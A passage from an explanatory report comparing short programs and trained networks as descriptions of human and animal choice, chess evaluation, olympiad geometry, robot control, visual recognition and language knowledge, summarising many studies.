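where β sets how strongly the learner favours the best option. If β is 0.1, one key has a value of 54 and the other three have values of 40, the model gives the first key a probability of 57 per cent and each of the others 14 per cent. The whole model has two adjustable numbers, α and β.

Researchers test a model by fitting its adjustable numbers to part of the data. They then use it to predict each choice in the rest of the data from the choices and rewards that came before. No model will get every choice right, because people are partly unpredictable. To estimate how much of the behaviour is predictable, researchers train a flexible neural network on the same data and use its score.

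Eckstein and colleagues tested their models on people whose choices were not used to fit them. The best version of their short model, with six adjustable numbers, predicted 60.6 per cent of choices. A recurrent network predicted 68.3 per cent, and guessing would get 25 per cent. The short model's improvement over guessing was therefore about four-fifths of the network's. The true gap between the two models may be larger, because the network's lead grew as the researchers gave it more data.

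### What the short model leaves out

The short model could be predicting less well because it uses the wrong formula or because it tracks the wrong information. To find out which, Eckstein and colleagues replaced parts of it with small networks. The first replacement could learn any update rule, but it used only the information the original rule used: the latest reward and the current value of the chosen key. With this replacement, the model predicted 60.8 per cent of choices, hardly better than the original, and the rule it learned was close to the original rule. A better formula with the same inputs would therefore barely improve the predictions.

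The score was much higher when the model could use other information. It rose to 65.4 per cent when the update could also depend on the values of the other keys, and to 68.3 per cent, the same as the unrestricted network, with a memory of earlier rewards and choices. A running average is higher for a key that paid 80 and then 60 than for one that paid 40 and then 60, but people were more likely to stay with a key whose payments were rising. They also tended to press one key many times in a row, then try all four in turn. The model with memory reproduced these habits, but its memory is itself a recurrent network, so the experiment doesn't show whether a few lines of code could do the same.

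Eckstein and colleagues adapted this method from a 2021 study of risky choice by Joshua Peterson and colleagues, who collected a very large set of people's choices between gambles. Classic theories of risky choice give each possible payoff a subjective value, weight it by a subjective version of its probability, and add up the results. Peterson's team replaced parts of these theories with neural networks, so each step of their search tested a whole family of formulas at once. The flexible networks predicted people's choices better than existing theories did, and the search produced a new theory that was more accurate than the existing ones but kept much of their structure.

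### Searching for better programs

Researchers choose a hybrid model's structure in advance, which limits what it can discover, as *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Program search has more freedom. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) adapted FunSearch to look for programs that predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies. For all three species, the programs it found predicted choices better than the best models that scientists had written by hand. However, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple network significantly outperformed both the new programs and the older models on the rat data.

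A stronger search has since closed most of that gap. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that fit five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies. It scored each model by the typical probability the model gave to the choice the subject actually made. On average, the best-fitting programs came within 0.05 percentage points of the networks. In a four-key task with people, the programs beat the handwritten model by 5.8 points and trailed the network by 0.9. On the monkey data, the network did worse than even the handwritten model, probably because it had too little data to learn from, so beating the network there is weak evidence that a program fits well.

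These programs fit well partly because they are long. They had 2.7 times as many lines as the handwritten models and scored about 13 times higher on a standard estimate of how much effort code takes to understand. Kasenberg and colleagues then ran a second search for simpler programs. When they let a program lose up to half of the improvement over the handwritten model, the search found programs that usually fit on a page and were on average simpler than the handwritten ones. A page of code can therefore beat the models experts wrote, but matching a network has so far taken much longer programs.

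One finding casts doubt on the Rescorla–Wagner rule itself. The programs for the four-key task seemed to update the chosen key's value gradually, but Kasenberg and colleagues found that they could simplify this step by replacing the old value with the latest reward. That is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with α set to 1, so the learner remembers only the last reward from that key. The values of the other keys drifted towards the recent average reward. If people learn this way, a high reward from two or more rounds ago should make them more likely to switch, because it has raised the value of the other keys but no longer affects the value of the current one. The researchers found this pattern in the data, and the standard rule does not predict it.

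The programs may still work differently from the brain. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that an automated search can find several programs whose behaviour is indistinguishable. It also warns that a search guided by a language model inherits biases from the model's training data, so it could overlook mechanisms that psychologists have never considered.

### Networks with one or two units

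In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained small recurrent networks on the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice in tasks with two options. Networks with one to four units predicted these choices about as well as larger networks and better than more than 30 classic models, though some of the improvements were small. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 weights, while the classic models have two to ten adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, 80 weights take up 320 bytes, so these networks are also compact descriptions of the animals' behaviour.

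The fitted networks are also small enough to inspect. In a network fitted to one monkey, the value of an option that had just gone unrewarded drifted towards the value of the other option. The researchers had expected it to drift towards zero. A standard learning formula had predicted less well than the two-unit network, but adding this drift to the formula closed most of the gap.

Predicting people's choices took larger networks than predicting animals' choices, and networks with five to 20 units did best. The human tasks had more options or more stages, so the difference may reflect the tasks as much as the species. Each person had made only 150 to 200 choices, too few to train a network on, so Ji-An and colleagues first trained a large network on everyone's data. Then, for each person, they trained a small network to imitate the large one.

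### One model for 160 experiments

A formula for learning from rewards can't predict how people respond to logic puzzles or moral dilemmas. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many kinds of task with one model, Centaur. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, to predict each choice.

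In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than short models designed for the task. Its average error was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the short models. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person actually made, compared with about 57 per cent for the short models. The comparison somewhat favours Centaur, because each short model had to use the same parameter values for everyone, while Centaur could use a person's earlier choices to adapt to their habits.

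Centaur also did much better than a short model when the task changed. The short model, fitted to a task with two options, had an error of 0.98 when applied to one with three, not much better than the 1.10 from guessing. Centaur's error was 0.42. A formula that describes people well in one experiment may therefore not capture what they carry over to the next.

Under the two-part code from the start of this report, the short models give a much shorter total description of this dataset than Centaur does, although they predict less well. Centaur's lower error saves about 0.17 bits per choice, or roughly 230 kilobytes if the same saving applied to all ten million choices. The weights added to Llama to make Centaur take up about 210 megabytes, even without counting Llama itself. With enough data, Centaur would give the shorter description, and a general model can also handle experiments for which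 nobody has written a formula.

Kasenberg and colleagues object that models like Centaur prioritise prediction over explanation. They call the hope that researchers might later extract an explanation by taking the network apart "somewhat speculative". Binz and colleagues accept that Centaur has yet to be turned into a theory, but give one example of how it might help, from an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this strategy scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5.

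The researchers then used Centaur to improve the formula by looking at the choices that Centaur predicted and the formula missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A short rule that took a weighted average of the two strategies scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

### Short programs for wrong answers

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for programs that reproduce people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles. Each answer is a whole grid, so people can go wrong in many more ways than when they press one of four keys.

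They started with a correct program for each puzzle, written in a language with 160 primitives. They gave a language model the program and one person's wrong answer, and asked it to change up to eight lines so that the program would produce that answer. They ran each edited program and kept it if its grid matched the person's, allowing up to two mismatched cells in all but the smallest grids. They had already removed likely mouse slips and trivial answers, such as copies of the input.

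The edited programs reproduced 3,636 of the remaining 7,402 wrong answers, or 49.1 per cent, with changes to about three lines on average. On the training puzzles alone, they reproduced 52.5 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 25.8 per cent for an exhaustive search through more than 16 million single-line edits.

In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not the third. Many of the programs fitted to wrong answers were simpler than the correct ones in this way, and on the training puzzles they were 19 per cent shorter on average. The method favours shorter programs, because an edit can make other lines unnecessary but can't lengthen the program. When LeGris and colleagues applied it to correct answers as a check,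 the programs were only 5 per cent shorter, so most of the simplification seems to come from the mistakes.

This test is easier to pass than predicting someone's next choice, because the language model is given the answer before it proposes a program. Only 22.6 per cent of the reproduced answers had programs that got even one of the puzzle's examples right. People are unlikely to infer a rule that contradicts every example they were shown, so many of the programs probably match the answer without being the rule the person had in mind.

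LeGris and colleagues caution that their programs describe the rule someone may have applied, not how the person arrived at it. Several programs often reproduce the same answer. On 148 errors the researchers created themselves, the method found a matching program for almost every one, but it recovered the original program only about two-thirds of the time. The method also reproduced between 51 and 63 per cent of the wrong answers from two language models, even though those models use billions of weights to produce their answers.

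The search may have failed to reproduce half of the answers partly because some people used rules more elaborate than the correct one, which the method is poorly suited to finding. Others may have used rules that take more edits to reach, or followed no consistent rule. The search also tried only 15 sets of edits per answer, and on the training puzzles it missed 11 per cent of the answers that a single-line edit could reproduce. The unexplained half is therefore weak evidence that human reasoning on ARC is hard to describe briefly. A three-line edit is also not a complete description, because it depends on the correct program and on a language designed for these puzzles.

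### Few stimuli and few actions

Most of these experiments offer two to four actions at a time and reduce everything that happens to a few numbers, which makes short descriptions easier to find. Ji-An and colleagues say they expected very small networks to be enough for the animal tasks because the tasks are so simple. Centaur's experiments are more varied, but its researchers included only those they could put into words without losing much information.

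The models also leave out much of the mental work, because their inputs have already been processed. A learning formula is given "key 3, 70 points", which a person has to read from a screen. Formulas for risky choice likewise take payoffs and probabilities as numbers, whereas language models can read the description that people saw, as *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) points out. The programming language that LeGris and colleagues used has ready-made functions for finding objects in a grid. Someone choosing a restaurant also learns from past rewards, but has to work out the value of each option from what they know about food, prices and the friends coming along. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can only adjust those values after the meal.

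## Hybrid systems: what engineers write as code and what they leave to networks

A psychologist's formula can start from a ready-made list of payoffs, but a working robot or chess program has to handle every step from its inputs to its actions. Engineers decide which steps to write as code and which to leave to trained networks. They have good reason to use code where a few lines will do, because it is fast, exact and easy to correct. Their choices are therefore evidence about which functions have short programs, although they may use a network for a function whose short program nobody has found yet.

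### Chess

Most chess programs still follow Shannon's division between a search procedure and an evaluation function, the formula that scores positions. A program that searched every line of play to the end would be short and play perfectly, but it would need too much computation. Chess programs therefore stop the search after a certain number of moves and use the evaluation function to score the positions reached.

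Many programs use a refinement called alpha-beta search, which skips moves that can't affect the result. Suppose a program playing White has found a move that keeps the game level against Black's best reply. It then finds that one of Black's replies to a second move wins a knight. That reply already makes the second move worse than the first, so the program can reject the move without looking at Black's other replies. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) means scoring 729 million positions. If alpha-beta examines the best moves first, it needs to score only about 54,000 and still finds an equally good move. The core of the procedure takes about 20 lines of code.

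The evaluation function has been harder to keep short. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, long used a formula that experts had built from chess concepts and tuned by playing huge numbers of test games. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network that could also evaluate positions. After each move, the program recalculates only part of the network, so the network runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

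Both versions used alpha-beta search, so a match between them mainly tested how well they judged positions. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network version won 24,193 of 60,000 fast games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is 63 per cent of the points, or a lead of 93 points on the Elo rating scale. In a second test, with more time and more processors, the lead was 89. The network version won even though it examined only about half as many positions per second, a figure Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, puts the first full release with the network about 130 points above the previous one. In 2024 the Stockfish developers removed the handwritten formula and added a second network for positions that are easy to judge.

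A network soon beat the formula that the developers had spent years improving, which supports the prediction that judgement takes a longer description than search. But computers using handwritten formulas had surpassed the best human players decades earlier, so a fairly compact judgement combined with a fast search is enough for superhuman chess. The network makes the program stronger still. The developers trained it on scores from searches of millions of positions, so it learned to estimate immediately what the older program could work out only by looking ahead.

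*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) took this idea much further and removed the search. The researchers had Stockfish score 15.3 billion moves, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single machine, and trained transformers to predict the scores. The largest transformer, with 270 million weights, scores every legal move and plays the best. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299, perhaps partly because they punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. It also sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game, so when it was far ahead, the researchers had Stockfish choose among the transformer's best moves.

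A large network can therefore do much of what a search does, but inefficiently. In a tournament between programs, increasing the transformer from nine million weights to 270 million raised its rating by 274 points. Adding a modest search to the network of another program, Leela Chess Zero, raised its rating by 440 points, enough to score about 93 per cent against the version without search. The same search added 478 points to AlphaZero. These comparisons are rough because the programs differ in other ways, but a short piece of search code improved play more than a thirtyfold increase in weights did.

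Search has weaknesses too. A search that stops after a fixed number of moves may not recognise a fortress, a position in which the weaker side has a defence that its opponent can never break. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a transformer with about 240 million weights correctly judges a fortress as drawn and finds the only move that keeps the draw.

### Geometry

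In geometry, the part that engineers first gave to a network turned out to be easier to write as code. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which works on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Its symbolic engine applies a fixed list of rules repeatedly until it proves the goal or can derive no new facts. The engine also does algebra with angles, ratios and distances.

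Some geometry proofs need a point that isn't in the original diagram. For example, to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC has equal angles at B and C, you can add the midpoint M of BC. The line AM splits the triangle into two smaller ones whose three sides match, so their angles match too. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that purely symbolic deduction can't introduce new points like M. AlphaGeometry's language model therefore suggests a new point whenever its symbolic engine gets stuck, and the engine tries again.

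*ResearchClawBench* (2026) reports that AlphaGeometry's deduction engine alone solved 14 of 30 IMO problems and the whole system solved 25. When its developers replaced the language model with handwritten rules for adding points, the system solved 18. An average gold medallist would solve 25.9. From these results, deduction appears to be something that can be written as a short program, while deciding which point to add appears to require a network trained on 100 million artificial problems.

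That conclusion soon weakened. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, retested an algebraic method that the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978. It turns a diagram into equations and checks whether the conclusion follows from them. Take the theorem that a triangle drawn in a semicircle has a right angle. Put the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the third corner at (x, y). The corner lies on the circle, so

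x² + y² − 1 = 0.

The two sides that meet there are perpendicular if

(x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0.

Multiplying out the second equation gives the first, so the theorem is true. Harder problems have many equations, and Wu's method removes one variable at a time by dividing polynomials, then checks whether there is a remainder.

The AlphaGeometry team had credited Wu's method with solving ten of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues solved 15 with it on a laptop, 14 of them in under five seconds each. When they combined it with the symbolic engine, they solved 21 without a neural network. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed, so together the two systems solved 27. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, object that Wu's method uses too much time and memory and that its proofs are of little interest to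 human readers. In the laptop tests, it either found a proof quickly or ran out of memory.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced the language model with simple rules for choosing which points to add. They first rewrote the symbolic engine to run about 20 times faster and added points at random. This solved 25 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry had claimed (they report that one of AlphaGeometry's proofs is wrong). Adding the rules raised the total to 28. The rules give priority to points that lie on more lines or circles than their definition requires, such as a midpoint that also falls on a circle. The program finds these points by calculating coordinates and needs only ordinary processors.

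For these problems, then, short rules could decide where to add a point, and the developers who got only 18 had tried the wrong ones. However, Duan and colleagues consider the 30 problems fairly easy, with an average difficulty of 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 7. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) used a wider set of 50, covering all the contest's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The improved system solved 42, and its engine alone solved 16. Two of the eight failures involved techniques that nobody had programmed into the engine.

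Networks also now need less training data for this job and can do more of it. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) reports that a symbolic engine and a language model fine-tuned on only 100,000 artificial problems solved 22 of the 30 problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts that experimental models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level across the whole 2025 IMO by writing proofs in ordinary language. These models didn't need a geometry engine, so a large enough network can learn the deduction that engineers had written as code.

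### Checking proofs and finding them

Checking a proof is much easier to program than finding one. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule. With one rule, which says that P and "P implies Q" together give Q, a complete checker takes six lines of Python:

```
def check(proof, axioms):
    for i, s in enumerate(proof):
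        earlier = proof[:i]
        if s not in axioms and not any((p, "->", s) in earlier for p in earlier):
            return False
    return True
```

Lean, a programming language that mathematicians use to write and check proofs, has a richer set of rules but works on the same principle. A small program called the kernel checks every step. The tools that help people write proofs can be large and even contain mistakes, because the kernel still checks the proofs they help produce. Scientific American wrote of OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids that a Lean certificate "all but guarantees" correctness.

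The checker looks at each step once, but anyone searching for a proof has to choose the steps. If there are 20 plausible choices at each point and the proof has 50 steps, there are about 10^65 possible sequences. A program that tries them all is short but, like one that plays perfect chess, needs far too much computation to run, so the trained network is used to judge which steps are promising.

OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows how different the two tasks can be. The conjecture says, roughly, that problems in which many constraints must hold at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026). *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof had a Lean certificate before people understood it, which was possible because the kernel can check a proof that nobody understands.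 Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, told Aaronson that the proof uses a recursive construction to invent "a completely new bizarre code", and that she couldn't read the paper without help from AI.

The proof was one of hundreds that OpenAI released together. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The searches were fairly cheap, but only because a very large network guided them. They also note that 42 per cent of the results came with complete Lean certificates, and that someone still has to compare each formal statement with the original problem. Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement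 matches what mathematicians meant.

Nobody has shown that finding such proofs requires a large network. Wu's method is a compact program that finds proofs in part of geometry, and other fields may have similar, undiscovered methods. But an efficient method that works for every field is much less likely, because deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is NP-hard, as is fitting the best formula to data.

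### Programs that call vision networks

Engineers who build robots divide the work in a similar way. Tziafas and Kasaei (2022), in *Enhancing Interpretability and Interactivity in Robot Manipulation*, built a system that translates a question or instruction into a short program. For "How many mugs are left of the bowl?", such a program might be:

`count(left_of(find("mug"), find("bowl")))`

Counting takes one line of ordinary code, and so does comparing positions once the objects have coordinates. The program is short only because `find` calls a trained network to recognize the mugs.

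*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes the same division in software that operates a computer. The software turns an AI agent's successful clicks and keystrokes into a reusable program, but replaces each screen position with a description such as "the search button". A network then finds the button each time the program runs. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes the code that tells a humanoid robot where to stand and what to reach for, while a trained controller moves the robot's body.

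Other engineers train a single network, called an end-to-end model, to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang et al., 2026) compared an end-to-end model called π0 with a hybrid on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. In this version, a simulated robot arm moved blocks instead of discs. The hybrid had a symbolic planner, a network that located the blocks, and small networks that carried out each movement.

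| | Hybrid | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99% | 87% |
| Three-block puzzle | 95% | 34% |
| Four-block puzzle, not in the training data | 78% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 0.83 kJ | 7.96 kJ |

The hybrid's lead on three blocks came largely from its more reliable movements rather than its symbolic planning. Most of the end-to-end model's failures were clumsy movements. The three-block puzzle takes seven moves. If each succeeds 87 per cent of the time, all seven succeed about 38 per cent of the time, close to the observed 34. The researchers also trained a version of π0 to follow a planner's instructions, but it completed no puzzles even with perfect plans.

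Replacing planning with code may account for only part of the energy savings in Duggan and colleagues' hybrid, which also used small networks. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a robot system made of smaller networks, with no symbolic planner, used six to 15 times less energy per decision than seven larger models.

Hybrids have done well in less artificial tests too. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines ready-made vision networks with a planner and needs no robot training data. One network estimates distances, another suggests ways to grip objects, and a vision-language model turns an instruction into a goal such as `On(crackers, tray)`. The planner then searches for a sequence of movements that achieves the goal. When a drink can blocked the crackers, the planner added a step to move the can first. On real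 robots, the system had a higher average success rate and finished faster than an end-to-end model trained on 350 hours of demonstrations. Most of its failures were unstable grips. It observes the scene only once, before moving, so it can't respond when an object slips.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model reads a few facts from the scene and a symbolic planner chooses the actions. It reports success rates of 94.5 to 99.5 per cent in one simulated household environment and 90.3 to 97.8 per cent in another. *NS-VLA* (2026) leaves more to the trained network, using a symbolic plan to guide it through each stage of a task. Over 100 trials on a real robot arm, this system succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an end-to-end model.

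People had simplified all these tasks in advance. The Towers of Hanoi has exact rules and a three-line solution for any number of blocks. Duggan and colleagues' planner learned the rules from demonstrations, but people had labelled the steps. Shen and colleagues' system mainly picks things up and puts them down, and its designers defined those actions. A planner can be short when someone has already decided which objects and actions matter. Folding laundry or cooking would be a harder test, because it is less obvious which facts are relevant.

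### Engineering habit

Engineers may choose between code and networks more out of habit than because of what each function requires. They know textbook methods for search and planning, so they write those parts as code. They have large collections of labelled images, so they train networks to recognise objects. These habits can mislead them. In geometry, a few rules did a job that seemed to need a network. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) likewise reports that programs found by a search using a language model can control simulated systems about as well as trained networks.

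A better test would be to let machines choose what to write as code and what to leave to networks. In *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote and repeatedly revised whole robot-control programs. On a set of tasks with rearranged objects and altered instructions, the resulting program succeeded 45 per cent of the time, compared with 12.83 per cent for π0.5, an end-to-end model. The program used networks to recognise and grip objects and code for the rest, as a human engineer might. But the researchers had supplied those networks as ready-made functions, so the agents had little reason to look for code that could replace them.

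Habit is a poor explanation for Stockfish's switch from a formula to a network. Its developers were used to writing formulas, and they test proposed changes over thousands of games and keep what wins. But they had improved the formula mostly by hand, and an automated search like AlphaEvolve might find a much better one. If the best formula from a large search of this kind still lost to the network by 90 points at the same speed, that would be strong evidence that judging chess positions needs more than a few pages of code.

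## Perception, word meaning and world knowledge: attempts to write them down

A robot's program can count mugs in one line because a trained network finds the mugs first. Researchers spent decades trying to write the object-finding part by hand as well. Others tried to write down what words mean, or what everybody knows about the world.

### Hand-designed features

Until 2012, the best programs for recognising objects relied on features that people had designed. In 2005, Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published one of the most successful designs, which they used to find pedestrians. Their program divides a window of 64 by 128 pixels into small squares and measures the strength of the edges in each square along nine directions. It then adjusts these measurements for local contrast, so that shadows make little difference. This produces 3,780 numbers. The program multiplies each number by a weight,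 adds up the results and reports a person if the total is high enough. The code is short, and the weights, learned from examples, take up only about 15 kilobytes.

This worked well because people who are standing or walking have similar outlines, but most objects vary more. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The best entry with hand-designed features was wrong 26.2 per cent of the time. AlexNet, a network with about 60 million weights that learned its own features from 1.2 million photographs, was wrong 15.3 per cent of the time. Within a few years networks had brought the error below 4 per cent, and few researchers still designed features by hand.

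In the competition, learned features beat the ones people had thought of. But as with Stockfish's formula, nobody had run a large automated search for something better.

Hand-written formulas have lasted longer as descriptions of the first stages of vision. Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026) found in *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* that some hand-made models still match V1, the first area of the cortex to process images, better than deep networks do. Deep networks were already far better, however, at matching a later area that responds to whole objects.

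### Curve detectors written by hand

Researchers have also rewritten an early part of a vision network. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) studies InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. One of its layers has ten neurons that respond to curves, each to a different orientation. The researchers worked out how the network builds these neurons, then wrote replacement weights from scratch.

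The network builds its curve detectors up over five layers. The first neurons each respond to small patches of light and dark stripes at a particular angle. Later neurons combine these into short lines, then into longer lines and rough curves. A curve detector has positive weights for lines that lie along its curve, so it responds when lines appear at the matching angles and positions.

The replacement has about 50,000 weights, roughly 1 per cent of the number in InceptionV1, but a small Python program sets them all. The program can be small because the ten detectors have the same design at different angles, and so do many of the neurons that feed them. Someone who understands one detector can produce the others by rotating it.

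The hand-written neurons responded in about the same way as the originals when the researchers showed both sets artificial curves of many sizes and orientations. They handled varied colours and textures less well. Matching responses to artificial curves is also an easier test than preserving the whole network's accuracy on photographs. Chris Olah, one of the researchers, said in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that hand-written parts can replace the originals in a network, but that nobody can write a whole image classifier this way.

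The earlier work on curves also missed some detectors, which Gorton (2024) found by separating the activity of InceptionV1's early layers into a larger number of features. Some of these detectors involved neurons that had seemed to have no clear meaning.

Olah describes another circuit with a short plan, which detects dog heads. One path through the network detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. Each path suppresses the other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way. But the plan starts from neurons that already detect snouts and fur, and those neurons depend on many more weights.

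Research on the brain has had similar results. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained a large set of networks to predict how neurons in V4, a middle stage of a monkey's visual system, respond to photographs. They then compressed these networks into a separate small model for each neuron, with about 5,000 times fewer weights and equal accuracy. The small models had similar early filters and differed mainly in how they combined those filters. A single V4 neuron can therefore have a fairly compact description, but recognising an object takes many neurons.

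Recognising one category in AlexNet takes far more weights than detecting a curve does. Andrade (2025) describes scoring each connection by how much it contributes to a category, then removing the lowest-scoring ones. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, circuits typically needed 5 per cent of the connections to keep 85 per cent of the original score on a test of how well the circuit stands in for the full network. If that share applied to AlexNet's weights, one category would need about three million of them.

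### Writing a classifier from a description

Asking a language model to write a neural network's weights is a new way to test whether anyone can put perception into words. Goworek and colleagues tested digit-recognition networks whose weights GPT-6 Astra had written without seeing any images. The networks recognised 74 to 86 per cent of the 0s and 1s but 17 to 23 per cent of the 9s.

Medical images should be easier, because textbooks describe what doctors look for. In *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging*, Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (2026) asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to write small networks for X-rays, ultrasound and scans, again without seeing any images. They scored each network by how often it ranked an image with a finding above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1. Over six tasks, Opus averaged 0.719 and Astra 0.711. A network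 of the same design, trained on only 256 labelled images, averaged 0.828.

On a seventh task, the networks had to tell whether a uterus bends forwards or backwards. Opus scored 0.764. Astra scored 0.136, so its networks had the two classes reversed. Astra had followed the textbook definition and looked for a bend, but in a part of the image where these pictures don't show one. Training on 117 images gave a score of 0.996.

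The trained and written networks in this comparison have the same number of weights, at most 6,974, which take up less than 28 kilobytes at 32 bits each. The written networks did worse even though a better description of the same length existed. The language models lacked the right values for the weights, which are hard to get from a verbal description but easy to get from a few hundred examples. Some perceptual abilities may be hard to write down even if their descriptions are not especially long.

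Larger photographs are harder still. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026), Opus wrote networks to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes from their pixels. The networks were right 21 to 28 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. In another test, a trained vision network first turned each photograph into visual features. Opus looked at five example images for each feature, named what they showed and wrote a table linking features to classes. The table was right 96.1 per cent of the time. Training on 100 labelled images with the same features did about as well, so nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from pixels to features.

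*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) suggests why. Like Astra's Breakout network, the networks that language models write seem to be "programs in network form". If so, these networks will do badly wherever there is no program to start from.

### How much does a cat take?

Online forum participants have argued over whether recognising cats could have a simple core. One doubted it, arguing that a system recognises a cat by its whiskers, ears, fur and tail, and has to know a lot about the world to tell these from everything else. He argued that compressing that knowledge would lose some of it.

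Another replied that engineers routinely shrink image classifiers to a tenth or a hundredth of their size so that they can run on phones. One way is distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. The sceptic answered that a distilled network is still full of learned features, with the redundant parts removed. His opponent accused him of moving the goalposts and said that new algorithms often reduce the computation needed by several orders of magnitude.

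They were partly arguing about different questions. One was how large the store of features has to be, and the other was whether there has to be a store at all. A third participant agreed that vision won't fit into 100 lines of Python without machine learning, and asked whether it takes megabytes, gigabytes or terabytes.

*SqueezeNet* (Iandola et al., 2016) showed that a redesigned and compressed network could match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet categories in under half a megabyte, about 500 times less than AlexNet's own weights. Large savings are therefore possible. But the compressed network still consists of learned numbers, and it is some 20,000 times as long as the program for addition modulo 113. Nobody has shown that a few kilobytes would be enough.

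### The size of a language

Knowledge of a language also seems to take up little space. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how many bits an English-speaking adult has learned about the language, assuming a vocabulary of 40,000 words.

| Kind of knowledge | Estimated bits | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 0.006% |
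| Word forms | 400,000 | 3.2% |
| Word meanings | 12,000,000 | 96.1% |
| Word frequencies | 80,000 | 0.6% |
| Syntax | 700 | 0.006% |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.56 megabytes. Medical Xpress' *Researchers estimate it takes approximately 1.5 megabytes of data to store language* (2019) compares this with a single digital picture. A child would have to take in nearly 2,000 bits a day to learn that much in 18 years.

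Each word form takes about ten bits because many sequences of sounds are predictable. In English, for example, a word that starts with "str" almost certainly continues with a vowel. Each word's frequency takes two bits, enough to place the word in one of four bands from rare to common.

For syntax, Mollica and Piantadosi counted the ways of grouping the words in a set of example sentences. "Old men like warm soup" has five words, which can be joined two groups at a time in 14 ways. Picking the right one, in which "old" goes with "men" and "warm" with "soup", takes log₂ 14 = 3.8 bits. Adding up the bits for the main kinds of English sentence gives about 700 bits, or 88 bytes. They report that syntax remains a tiny part of the total even under their most generous assumptions.

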